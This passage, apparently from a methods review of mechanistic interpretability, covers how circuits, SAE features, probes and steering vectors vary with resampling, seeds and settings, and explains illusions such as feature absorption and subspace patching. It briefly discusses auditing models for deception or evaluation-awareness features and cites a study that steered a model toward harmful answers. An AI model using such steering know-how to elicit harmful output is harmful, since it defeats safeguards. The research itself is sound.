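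A circuit here is a set of edges, or connections between a model's components. To find one, researchers measure how much each edge affects the output on each prompt, average over the prompts, and keep the edges with the largest average effects. Each step can introduce variation. Méloux and colleagues first measured the effects exactly in gpt2-small by patching every edge separately. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect.

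Exact patching is slow because gpt2-small has 32,491 edges, so most researchers approximate it with gradients. The gradient measures how fast the output changes for a small change in an activation, and the approximation assumes that this rate stays constant. With this approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. The approximate effects were usually smaller than the exact ones and varied less in absolute terms, but more relative to their size.

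These figures describe how much an edge's effect varies between prompts, not how uncertain its average is. If the standard deviation is half the average, the standard error over 100 independent prompts is about 5% of the average. With the gradient shortcut, it might be 10% or more. That would be precise enough for many purposes, but a circuit either includes or excludes each edge, so a small shift in the averages can move edges across the cutoff and change the circuit.

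To see how much circuits change, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap resamples for each combination of model and task, and ran the full search on each. The resulting circuits had an average **Jaccard index** of 0.561. This index is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 edges with that overlap would share about 14 of them. Two random sets of 20 edges would almost never share any, so the overlap is far above chance, but it is too small for either circuit to count as *the* circuit for the task.

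The average overlap was 0.790 when the team generated fresh datasets and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. The team suggests that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than the individual edges are to resampling. This is hard to conclude from the comparison, partly because the team did not paraphrase the verb task, so the averages cover different experiments. On the five combinations of model and task that have all three figures, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh data and 0.80 for paraphrases, so the gap is real and larger than in the headline figures.

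Each bootstrap resample also contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts, because a given prompt has about a 37% chance of never being drawn. This does no harm for a plain average, since the repeated prompts make resamples vary about as much as fresh datasets would. Choosing edges by a cutoff may be more sensitive to the repeats.

However, the datasets probably differed too. On the recipient task, the answers of circuits from Llama-3.2-1B differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap, but on only 15% with fresh data. The answers of the circuit found using the original data, without resampling, differed on 65%. Resampling can't explain the gap between 65% and 15%, so it may not explain all of the difference in overlap either.

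Changing the analysis settings had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of the search on the year task found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. On the recipient task, the circuits from another pair of versions shared one edge, an overlap of 0.071. Within each pair, the circuits matched the full model's answers about equally often. An error bar based on one version alone would not have covered the difference between the two circuits.

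But a low Jaccard index does not always mean that two circuits conflict. For Llama-3.2-1B, one version of the search found 7 edges and another found 448, with a Jaccard index of 0.016. This is the value that results if the larger circuit contains all 7 edges of the smaller one, so the second search found the edges that were most important in the first, plus 441 others.

The contrast input also matters. Some researchers create it by adding random noise to the embeddings of the original prompt. Méloux and colleagues did this in gpt2-small with nine noise levels from 0.01 to 5, and found that the circuit depended on the level. The overlap between circuits varied most at a level of about 0.2. They point out that changing the noise changes the question, because the components that respond to a small disturbance may not be the ones that respond to a large one. The noise level is therefore part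 of the estimand, and a claim about "the circuit" should state it.

As a tentative minimum, they suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Only one of their eight combinations of model and task met this threshold, and its circuit had a single edge. The threshold is also harder to meet for small circuits. Replacing one edge lowers the overlap to 0.75 in a circuit of seven edges, but only to 0.90 in a circuit of 20.

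It may be more useful to report how often each edge appears across circuits. When the team varied many settings at once for gpt2-small on the year task, they obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A claim about those seven edges has much better support than a claim about any one circuit.

### How stable are automated interpretability scores?

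Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, redid four parts of the automated scoring of SAE features, one at a time. They showed the explaining model a new selection of texts that activate the feature, changed the corpus, switched to a different explaining model, and reworded the description. They ran these tests on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with four kinds of score:

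- **Simulation** asks a language model to predict how strongly the feature will be active, and correlates its predictions with the real values.
- **Detection** asks it to pick out the texts that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing** asks whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature.
- **Purity** measures whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly express the described concept.

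They measured reliability with the ICC. The groups are now features, and the repeated measurements are scores of the same feature under different conditions. A high ICC is therefore good here, because it means that most of the variation comes from real differences between features. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and above 0.75 as good. Each cell in this table gives the value for Pythia-160M first, then the value for Apertus-8B.

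| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Explaining model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a description made little difference to most scores, but choosing different example texts made most of them nearly useless for telling features apart. Low reliability across corpora is easier to justify, since a feature for legal language may really behave differently in computer code, but the scores also disagreed between two general collections of web text.

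Researchers often use these scores to compare types of SAE, so van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation came from the SAE's architecture. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, they attribute 59% of the variance to the random draw of example texts and less than 7% to architecture. Their appendix gives slightly different figures, 50% (95% confidence interval 46% to 54%) for the draw and 2% (1% to 5%) for architecture, but the conclusion is the same. If a paper compares two architectures using one draw each, the difference it reports could easily come from the draws.

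An average score can hide much of this variation. Across five draws, the average detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. But on average, fewer than one of the ten highest-scoring features in one draw was also in the top ten in another. Anyone using the scores to choose a feature for steering or monitoring would probably have chosen a different one after each draw.

Even the average simulation score varied widely between draws. On Pythia-160M it was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Each average covers more than 200 features, so if the choice of example texts affected each feature's score independently, the effects would mostly cancel out and the average would move by only about 0.02. The five draws also ranked in the same order in both models, with averages of 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in Pythia-160M and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 in Apertus-8B. Something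 common to all the features in a draw must have shifted their scores together.

The texts used for scoring are a likely cause of the instability, as Van der Ben and colleagues also suspect. For one feature, all five draws produced nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. If the texts are the cause, scores are clustered by draw just as responses are clustered by prompt, and scoring thousands more features in one draw would not help. A better choice of scoring texts might then remove much of the instability.

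### Retraining the sparse autoencoder

All of these scores are calculated for a fixed set of SAE features. But an SAE starts from random weights, and training it with a different random seed can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other, and counted the two as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both their encoder directions and their decoder directions. By this standard, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. Two smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%.

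The threshold is fairly generous, since it accepts directions up to 46 degrees apart. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The unmatched features had lower interpretability scores on average, but some scored well, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a feature with a good description may not reappear when the SAE is retrained.

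Stability depends on the design of the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with smaller dictionaries, longer training and an older method that penalises the total activity of the features. They found less with TopK, a newer design that allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found greater stability, with a feature reappearing on average in about 75% of the other SAEs. Their dictionaries were half the size of those trained on Pythia-160M, and they compared only decoder directions, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

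The average obscures two distinct groups of features. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. The unstable features more often responded to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them did little damage to the reconstructed activations. Together, though, they covered much the same region of activation space in every SAE, so each SAE seems to divide that region differently.

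Unstable features were also active less than half as often as stable ones. Deception and evaluation awareness are probably rare in the ordinary text used to train SAEs, so the features auditors care about may be among those most likely to change with the seed. An auditor can check by training a few more SAEs with different seeds and looking for the feature in each. Finding it in four out of four is encouraging but not conclusive, since a feature with a 50% chance of reappearing in each SAE would appear in all four about 6% of the time.

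### When several things vary at once

A study that redoes only one part will usually understate the total uncertainty. Suppose a team finds a deception feature with an SAE and measures how much steering along it changes the model's behaviour. If the prompts and the SAE seed vary independently, their contributions to the variance add up, roughly as

SE² = V(prompts)/P + V(seeds)/S,

where P is the number of prompts, S is the number of SAEs, and each V is the variance from one prompt or one seed to the next. Say that with 40 prompts and one SAE, the prompts contribute a standard error of 6 percentage points and the seed contributes 8. The total is √(36 + 64), or 10 points. Using 4,000 prompts would cut the first part to 0.6 points but leave the total at 8. Training four SAEs and keeping the original 40 prompts would bring it down to 7.2.

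A team with 4,000 prompts and one SAE would still report an error of 0.6 points, because it can't tell from one SAE how much others would differ.

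## Does the finding survive new prompts, contexts and interventions?

An error bar covers other prompts the team could have drawn from the same source, but auditors usually want to apply a finding to prompts from a different source. For example, a team may test a deception probe on short English questions, while the auditor needs it to work on a long transcript in which the model writes code. Adding more short questions or more training seeds can't show whether the probe works on that transcript.

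**Counterfactual robustness** means that a finding still holds when the input, context or intervention changes in ways that should not matter, and changes when it should. Testing a feature for this requires checking that its activation stays the same when only irrelevant details change, and that it changes when only the concept changes. Both checks are needed because a feature that is always equally active would pass the first, and a feature that responds to everything would pass the second.

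### Minimal pairs

Researchers can run both tests with **minimal pairs**, which are pairs of texts that differ in only one respect. Suppose someone labels an SAE feature "deception" because it is most active on texts in which one person deceives another. Many such texts contain the word "lie", and many come from novels, so the feature might stand for the word or for fictional dialogue instead. Three sets of pairs about a used car could separate these possibilities:

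| What changes | Example pair | Feature that should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The seller reads that the brakes passed (or failed) inspection, then tells the buyer "They passed" | Deception |
| The word "lie" | An honest seller suggests that the buyer lie down (or get down) to look at the brakes | The word "lie" |
| Fiction | The honest conversation appears in a novel (or in a sales record) | Fictional dialogue |

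The seller says the same thing in both versions of the first pair, so a feature that responds only to the seller's words would respond the same way to both. The third pair uses an honest seller because a dishonest one would raise a question about the claim itself. A model that writes a scene in which one character lies to another is not deceiving its reader, so an auditor who wants to know whether the model is deceiving its user needs a feature that doesn't respond to lying characters.

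These pairs still leave open other explanations, such as that the feature detects any false statement, since the deceptive seller's statement is always false. A fourth set could compare a seller who says "They passed" after reading the failed report with one who says it in good faith, not having seen the report. As Joshi and colleagues point out, researchers can't separate two concepts unless they observe cases where one changes without the other.

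The researcher also has to decide in advance how small a change in the feature's reading counts as negligible. Suppose the reading rises by 2.0 on average in the deception pairs and by 0.1 in the "lie" pairs, with a 95% interval of −0.1 to 0.3 for the latter. The feature's response to the word is then probably no more than 15% of its response to deception. With only a few pairs, the interval might instead run from −1.5 to 1.7. The 0.1 rise is not statistically significant in either case, but with the wider interval the feature could still respond to the word almost as much as to deception.

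### Features that change meaning between datasets

The texts that most activate a feature can suggest a different label in each dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early example, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, it was most active on those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, it was most active on sentences that began with a date, and among sentences from novels, on those about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

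To see how common this was, the team looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of a sample of neurons, using four datasets. Two annotators judged whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern, without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences. However, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets. Random directions seemed just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 27 of 33 sets.

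Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT's activation space, where similar sentences lie close together and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble each other, but the similar sentences will be different ones in another dataset. They advise testing an interpretation on several datasets before accepting it.

### Features that miss true cases

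Reading the top texts also gives no evidence about a feature's **recall**, the share of true cases of the concept on which the feature is active. It does give some evidence about **precision**, the share of the feature's activations that are true cases, at least for strong activations.

Papers often combine precision and recall in an F1 score, equal to 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An F1 of 0.81 could mean perfect precision with 68% recall, or the reverse. An auditor needs to know which, because when a deception feature has low recall, its inactivity is only weak evidence that there was no deception.

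*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) identified one reason for low recall. The study examined how SAE features track a word's first letter, a property that is easy to check. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature detected words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most of these words but not on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a probe could detect its first letter.

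A second feature, which responds to variants of "short", supplied the first-letter information instead. Its direction contained a component of the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as the main feature's. But on "short" it was about five times as active as the main feature usually was, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than ablating any other feature did. After the team removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

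They call this **feature absorption**, and it results from the penalty on using many features at once. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can include the S direction in its "short" feature and leave the general S feature inactive. This reconstructs the activation equally well with one feature instead of two. The same can happen whenever one concept implies another. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a number feature that stops responding to dates and percentages once those have their own features.

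Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. They think their measure underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly replaces it. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, has since added measures of partial absorption.

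If an SAE has a separate feature for, say, false excuses, its general deception feature might miss them in the same way. This gap would be harder to notice than a missing S, since there is no simple way to check every case of deception. A partial remedy is to examine the cases that a probe detects but the feature misses, as Chanin and colleagues did.

### Probes on shifted data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes that read a model's activations directly with probes that read the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For eight of their 113 classification tasks, they tested both kinds of probe on data that differed systematically from the training data. They translated some prompts into another language, altered the spelling of names, and replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often did worse than the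 ordinary ones on the changed data, although one might expect interpretable features to transfer better.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The team measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random true case above a random false one, where guessing gives 0.5. A single SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French. When the team translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French.

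If a feature responds to "living room" but not to the French equivalent, that counts against the claim that it represents the concept, but not against the claim that it represents the English phrase. Researchers can't distinguish these claims with an English-only test set.

Another feature separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. Testing the feature on pairs of texts that differ only in the final full stop would have revealed this.

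### Steering that reverses on some inputs

Interventions can fail in similar ways. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two chat models on 40 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour or trait. For each question, they measured how strongly the model favoured the answer showing the behaviour at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and defined steerability as the slope of a line fitted to the results. On several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, so steering towards the behaviour made the model less likely to choose it on those questions.

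Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. On some datasets the models were easier to steer when the relevant answer was option A, and on others when it was option B. The same was true of "Yes" and "No". This happened even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these options in the data they used to construct the steering vectors.

The vectors usually still worked when the team added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, but less well on average. They transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to steer a model into doing something it normally wouldn't.

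*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on 36 of these datasets, found that steering moved about a third of all answers the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Random sampling did not cause these reversals, because the team calculated the scores directly from the model's outputs without sampling any text. They also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven prompt formats. The vectors performed about equally well, but their cosine similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some pairs were almost at right angles.

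Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in a similar direction and the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along that direction. In a longer treatment, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that steering is unreliable when no straight line approximates the behaviour well.

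Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no correlation across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B between how far apart the two groups of activations were and how well steering worked (r = −0.05). This seems to conflict with Braun and colleagues' finding, but the two may be compatible because Bas and Novak used the raw distance between the groups, while Braun and colleagues divided it by the spread within each group. Two groups that are far apart can still overlap if both are widely spread.

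Steering can also change behavior other than the behavior it targets. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning up a feature that is active on discussions of gender bias increased gender bias scores by 10% and age bias scores by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views shifted the model's answers on immigration by about 22 percentage points, compared with 4 for a feature about immigration. The effects of steering with a feature therefore can't be reliably predicted from the texts that activate it.

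### Why one strength is not enough

Steering adds a direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv, where α is the steering strength. Model activations seem to concentrate in a small part of the available space. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models strong steering as pushing activations out of this region, where later layers can no longer process them reliably. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 features and found that its accuracy on a test of general knowledge always fell sharply at strengths outside −5 to 5.

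Even without such damage, a stronger push does not always have a larger effect. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, showed this mathematically for a simplified language model. There, the probability p of a token z changes with strength as

d log p(z)/dα = M(z) − M̄(α),

where M(z) measures how much the steering direction favours that token, and M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering shifts probability towards the favoured tokens, so the average rises with α. A token gains probability while its own M is above the average and loses it afterwards. Most tokens therefore rise, peak and fall, and only the most favoured keep rising. The peak also comes at a different strength in each context, so no single strength is best for every prompt. The simplified model assumes, unrealistically, that each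 token belongs to exactly one concept, but the team checked its predictions on eleven real language models.

Bas and Novak found the same rise and fall for whole behaviours as they increased the steering strength from 1 to 20, while the coherence and relevance of the answers fell throughout. The useful range can be very narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B towards harmful answers on 313 prompts. At strength 1 every answer was coherent, but only one was harmful. Only 63 answers were coherent at strength 3, and only four at strength 5. A count of coherent harmful answers would be low at strength 1 because steering has little effect, and at strength 5 because the model rarely writes sensible text.

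A **dose-response curve** shows the effect at many strengths. Pharmacologists use such curves to separate a drug's efficacy, the largest effect it can have, from its potency, which depends on the dose needed for half that effect (the midpoint). A single dose can't separate the two. Suppose steering raises a chat model's refusal rate by 30 percentage points at strength 10, and by 40 points when the same model works as an agent with tools. The agent might need less steering for the same effect, or steering might have a larger maximum effect on it. With a simple curve, where the effect is maximum × strength / (strength + midpoint), both explanations fit:

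| Strength | Chat (maximum 60, midpoint 10) | Agent, lower midpoint (60, 5) | Agent, higher maximum (80, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 40 | 48 | 53 | 64 |

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) steered six open models towards or away from refusal, both in chat and as agents, and measured the effect across a range of steering strengths. In all five cases that Pinto compared, the effect on the agent was larger than in chat at some strengths and smaller at others. In one case, the ratio of the two effects ranged from 0.84 to 10. An earlier study by Pinto had used one strength per model and described some models as amplifying steering and others as weakening it. The new results do not support that distinction.

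The curves also showed differences that testing a single steering strength would have missed. Llama-3.1-8B needed more steering as an agent than in chat to reach half the maximum effect (5.9 against 4.8), while Qwen2.5-7B needed much less (20.6 against 33.0). At one strength for each model, the ratios were 1.00 and 1.04, which would suggest that the setting made almost no difference. The Qwen result is stronger, because the Llama shift was no longer statistically clear in a stricter analysis.

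Dose-response curves can mislead too. In OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response rose nearly to its maximum at steering strength 30, then fell to about zero at 43 as its output became incoherent. The standard curve put the midpoint after this collapse, which made the agent seem much harder to steer than the chat model. Using the point where the response first passed halfway made it seem easier to steer instead. Pinto excluded this case, but anyone who had not measured coherence could have reported it as the largest effect of its kind in the study.

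An effect that appears at only one intervention strength, just before the model breaks down, is weak evidence for a feature. The effect may come from a pathway the model doesn't normally use, even if random directions don't produce it. The choice of noise level raises a similar problem for circuits.

### Which findings transfer to other models?

An auditor who studies one model may not need its features to exist in others. But developers replace and retrain models often, and much published research uses small open models in the hope that the results will apply to larger ones. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when they will. Trott proposes five ways in which a component in one model might correspond to a component in another:

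- **Function.** Both do the same job.
- **Position.** Both occur at a similar depth in the network.
- **Development.** Both appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relation.** Both interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration.** Both occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats shared function as the minimum for calling two components the same, and the other criteria as further evidence. To test this scheme, Trott looked for attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that attend mainly to the previous token. The study covered four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training seeds per size and 16 checkpoints per seed. In all four sizes, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, and a single growth curve explained 95% of the variation across all the models.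 Their position was much less consistent. Even among copies of the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others.

This is better evidence that timing transfers than that location does, but only for one very simple kind of component in closely related models. Trott identified the heads by where they attend and did not test how they affect the model's predictions, so the experiment does not show that they have the same function. Larger models also had heads that attended more strongly to the previous token, but this might partly be a selection effect, because Trott took the highest-scoring head in each model and larger models have more heads to choose from.

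Trott expects components that closely serve next-token prediction to transfer best. Concepts that researchers define in human terms, such as deception and evaluation awareness, are less promising candidates. Tan and colleagues provide some evidence about behaviours of this kind. They found that steering tended to work well on the same datasets in both of their models.

### Stating the tested range

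Joshi and colleagues recommend that papers name the estimand, the interventions they used and the conditions under which they expect the result to transfer. For steering, these conditions include the steering strengths, which are hard to compare between models because activations differ in size. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) addresses this by expressing strength as a fraction of the typical activation size. It tests each feature at 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and uses the highest one at which no more than 10% of the output is incoherent. Other papers could adopt this rule and also publish the results at the remaining 14 strengths.

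A statement of the tested range can be short. With invented numbers, it might read:

> Adding the direction at layer 15, at 0.05 to 0.30 times the typical activation size, raised the refusal rate on 400 single-turn English requests by 8 to 41 percentage points. At 0.30, it made refusal less likely on 12% of the requests. Above 0.30, more than 10% of answers were incoherent. In agent tasks, the largest increase in the refusal rate was 15 percentage points. The study did not test other languages or other models.

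Separate figures for chat and agent tasks are more useful than a combined average, which could hide the weaker effect on agents. An auditor with a Spanish transcript would also know from the last sentence that the claim needs a new test before it can support conclusions about that transcript.

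## What else could explain the same evidence?

A finding can have narrow error bars, beat its null models and hold up on new prompts, and still have the wrong explanation. If a rival explanation predicts the same results in every test so far, those results give no reason to prefer one over the other. For a claim such as "this direction represents refusal", six rivals come up repeatedly, and each calls for a different experiment:

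| Rival explanation | Experiment that could tell it apart |
|---|---|
| The direction stands for something that usually accompanies refusal, such as violent content | Vary one and hold the other fixed |
| The information is present, but the model doesn't use it | Remove the information and check whether refusals change in the expected way |
| The intervention woke a pathway that is normally dormant | Patch the whole component, then patch the direction without the part that later layers ignore |
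| A backup pathway hid the effect of an ablation | Ablate several components together |
| A different dictionary of features fits equally well | Repeat the analysis with dictionaries of other sizes and designs |
| The label came from the person or model reading the examples | Test the feature on texts where competing labels disagree |

Researchers can use minimal pairs to separate correlated concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe an SAE variant that learns from pairs of texts and, under stated assumptions, provably recovers the concepts that differ between them. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them.

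Several labels may also predict a feature's activity equally well. After reading a feature's top examples, one person might label it "refusal" and another "harmful request". The texts to test are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, because the two labels predict different activity there.

### When an ablation changes nothing

Suppose either of two components can make a model refuse. If researchers ablate only one, the other still produces the refusal, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and cites a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who found that other parts of a language model can compensate for an ablated one.

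Ablating both components would reveal their role, but researchers rarely know in advance which components to ablate together. A hundred components make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant, especially if researchers ablated only that component.

### The subspace illusion

Interventions can also produce an effect through a part of the model that plays no role in its ordinary behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation.

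To patch along a direction v of length 1, researchers measure how far each of two activations extends along it. They then shift one activation along v until its value matches the other's:

patched b = b + (pₐ − p_b)v,

where pₐ and p_b are the values of activations a and b along v. Everything at right angles to v stays the same.

Imagine a component whose activation has just two numbers. The first is 1 for the bomb request and −1 for the cake request, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for both requests, although raising it to 1 would make the model refuse. The model's real refusal signal bypasses this component entirely. Now a researcher patches from the bomb request into the cake request along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2:

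1. The bomb activation (1, 0) has a value of about 0.71 along the diagonal, and the cake activation (−1, 0) has a value of about −0.71.
2. The difference is about 1.41, or √2. Multiplying it by v gives (1, 1).
3. Adding this to the cake activation gives (0, 1).
4. The second number is now 1, so the model refuses to give the cake recipe.

Neither number normally affects refusal, even though the patch seems to have found the refusal direction. The first number differs between the requests but can't influence the output, while the second can influence the output but is always the same. The diagonal combines the two, so patching along it uses the difference in the first number to change the second.

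| What the researcher patches | Cake activation afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | Recipe |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | Recipe |
| Diagonal | (0, 1) | Refusal |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | Recipe |

Patching both numbers reveals the problem. The component then has exactly the activation it would have on a real bomb request, but the model still gives the recipe.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They gave it unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, the right next word after "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to" is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second, and that a processing block called the layer 8 MLP contributes almost nothing to that tracking. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that would make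 the model predict the wrong name, both in that block and in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output.

The next table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 47% | 141% |
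| The same direction without its ignored part | 14% | 128% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that has no influence on later layers. Patching the whole activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. (No part of the residual stream is strictly ignored, so the team removed the part that the three attention heads most relevant to this task don't read.)

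The MLP can contain many such directions, because it compresses 3,072 numbers into 768 and so discards at least three quarters of the dimensions. The team even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They had also tested their directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so the illusion can persist when the prompts change.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They use Makelov and colleagues' toy network, which turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output always equals x, and the signal travels through the third number. Patching that number from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives an output of 5, as it should. Patching along the sum of the first two directions, the supposed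 illusion, also gives 5. But when Wu and colleagues removed the part of the true direction that the output ignores, patching gave only 1.8, so this test would reject the true direction.

Their calculation doesn't rescale the remaining direction to length 1, which the patching formula requires. With that correction, the true direction passes with an output of 5, but the misleading one also passes, so the test can't separate them in this network with or without the correction. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in the toy case, because rotating the three coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

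The GPT-2 result could also mean that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the signal but normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is less likely, because it would require almost exact cancellation, probably in many MLPs. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP patches changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as failing to find any relevant structure. On any of these readings, the patch is poor evidence that GPT-2 relies on this MLP to track the names.

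### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

In a small enough network, researchers can list every candidate explanation and count how many pass the tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that compute simple logical functions. Its main example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways. For instance, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

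The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team searched it in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85. Then they looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logical operation, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.
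- **Algorithm first.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, changed the corresponding neurons in the network, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

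These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network may compute the same thing in two places. Also, a circuit that still works when the rest of the network is removed shows only what those neurons can do alone, which may differ from what they do in the full network.

Toy networks may also allow more rival explanations than real ones. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline was no longer significant after four tasks. Language models learn a great many tasks, so they might have fewer explanations for each, but nobody can run the full search on one to check. However, a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

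### Why more data doesn't settle it

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from any noise the researchers add. Testing them again would not rule out any of the 45,543 interpretations, because each one already gives the right answer every time.

An explanation lacks identifiability when other explanations fit the available measurements equally well. For example, if two people always stand on the scales together and their total is 150 kg, repeated weighings will make the total more precise but never show whether they weigh 70 and 80 kg or 60 and 90 kg. All the pairs that add up to 150 kg form an **equivalence class**, the set of answers that the available measurements can't distinguish. Weighing one person alone would determine both weights, since the other can be found by subtraction.

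So a different kind of evidence can help when more of the same kind can't. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised. A magnet distinguishes them. For a refusal feature, the equivalent might be testing the feature on harmful requests that the model answers, or ablating two components together.

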